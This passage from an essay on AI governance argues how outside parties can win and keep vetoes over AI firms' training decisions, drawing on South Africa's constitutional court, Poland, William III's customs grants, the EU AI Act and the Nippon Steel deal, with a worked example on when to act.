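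South Africa provides some support for this. The interim constitution of 1993 listed 34 principles that the final constitution had to respect, and created a Constitutional Court to check that it did. The ANC won nearly two-thirds of the seats in 1994, which gave it much more power than it had during the negotiations. But in September 1996 the court refused to approve the new constitution until the assembly changed it, and the assembly did. In 2021 the court sent Jacob Zuma, a former president from the ANC, to prison for contempt.

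The South African pact's other guarantees did not all survive. The smaller parties' right to cabinet posts ended with the 1999 election. In Poland, the communists' reserved seats in the lower house disappeared at the next election, in October 1991, because the communists could no longer insist on them and hardly anyone else wanted to keep them. The South African court, by contrast, had judges who could rule against the government, and lawyers, newspapers and opposition parties that found it useful. But the ANC had also wanted a strong court, so the party's obedience does not prove that the court could have restrained a hostile government.

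The people at AI firms who might defend a concession have mixed records. Some Anthropic employees want the company to train new models more slowly, The Irish Times reports. But OpenAI's employees helped defeat its board in 2023, when many stood to lose money. Anthropic's procedures include consulting its trust on changes to its scaling policy, yet the company still dropped its pause pledge. The trustees may have agreed with the change, or may not have thought it worth opposing.

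An auditor that depends on the firm for most of its income may also prefer to keep its client. A defender is more useful if someone else pays it and the firm cannot dismiss it. It also needs information, since it cannot object to a training run it does not know about. Courts meet the first two conditions better than employees or auditors do, but they usually act only when someone brings a case.

### Acting before the leverage goes

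An outsider that expects its leverage to fall would do best to ask for information first, because the firm gives up little by sharing test results and spending plans, and they help the outsider decide what to demand. It should then settle who can amend the agreement and who will enforce it, before negotiating the veto and a penalty that grows with the firm. It should hand over the money or chips last, preferably in instalments, so that the firm still needs something from it when the veto takes effect. Parliament kept its leverage over William III in the early 1690s by granting him the customs duties for a few years at a time instead of for life.

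An outsider that waits for better information may lose its chance to win a veto, but if it acts too soon it may win the wrong one. Suppose that one of two kinds of model will turn out to be dangerous, that each is equally likely to be the one, and that the outsider can win a veto over only one kind. A veto over the dangerous kind is worth 100 to the outsider, while a veto over the other does no good and blocks useful work worth 20. If it chooses today, its expected gain is half of 100 minus half of 20, or 40.

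If the party bargaining with the firm waits a year, it will know which model is dangerous, but the firm may no longer depend on it. Waiting is better if the party has more than a 40% chance of still being able to win the veto. Waiting is worth 70 with a 70% chance and 30 with a 30% chance, compared with 40 for acting now. These figures leave out any harm the dangerous model might do during the year, which would favour acting sooner.

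The outsider could reduce the risk by asking now for a right that covers both models and adjusting it later. The firm would demand more in return, because a broad veto could block more of its business. The European Union's AI Act has an adjustable rule. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but lets the European Commission change that threshold as the technology changes.

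The terms of a later review also matter. If the veto expires after three years unless both sides renew it, the outsider will have to win it again when it has less to offer. The outsider is better protected if the veto continues until both sides agree on a replacement, because the firm then has to offer something better. Nippon Steel wanted an expiry date so that the government would have to win its veto again with less to offer, and the government could refuse because Nippon did not yet own U.S. Steel.
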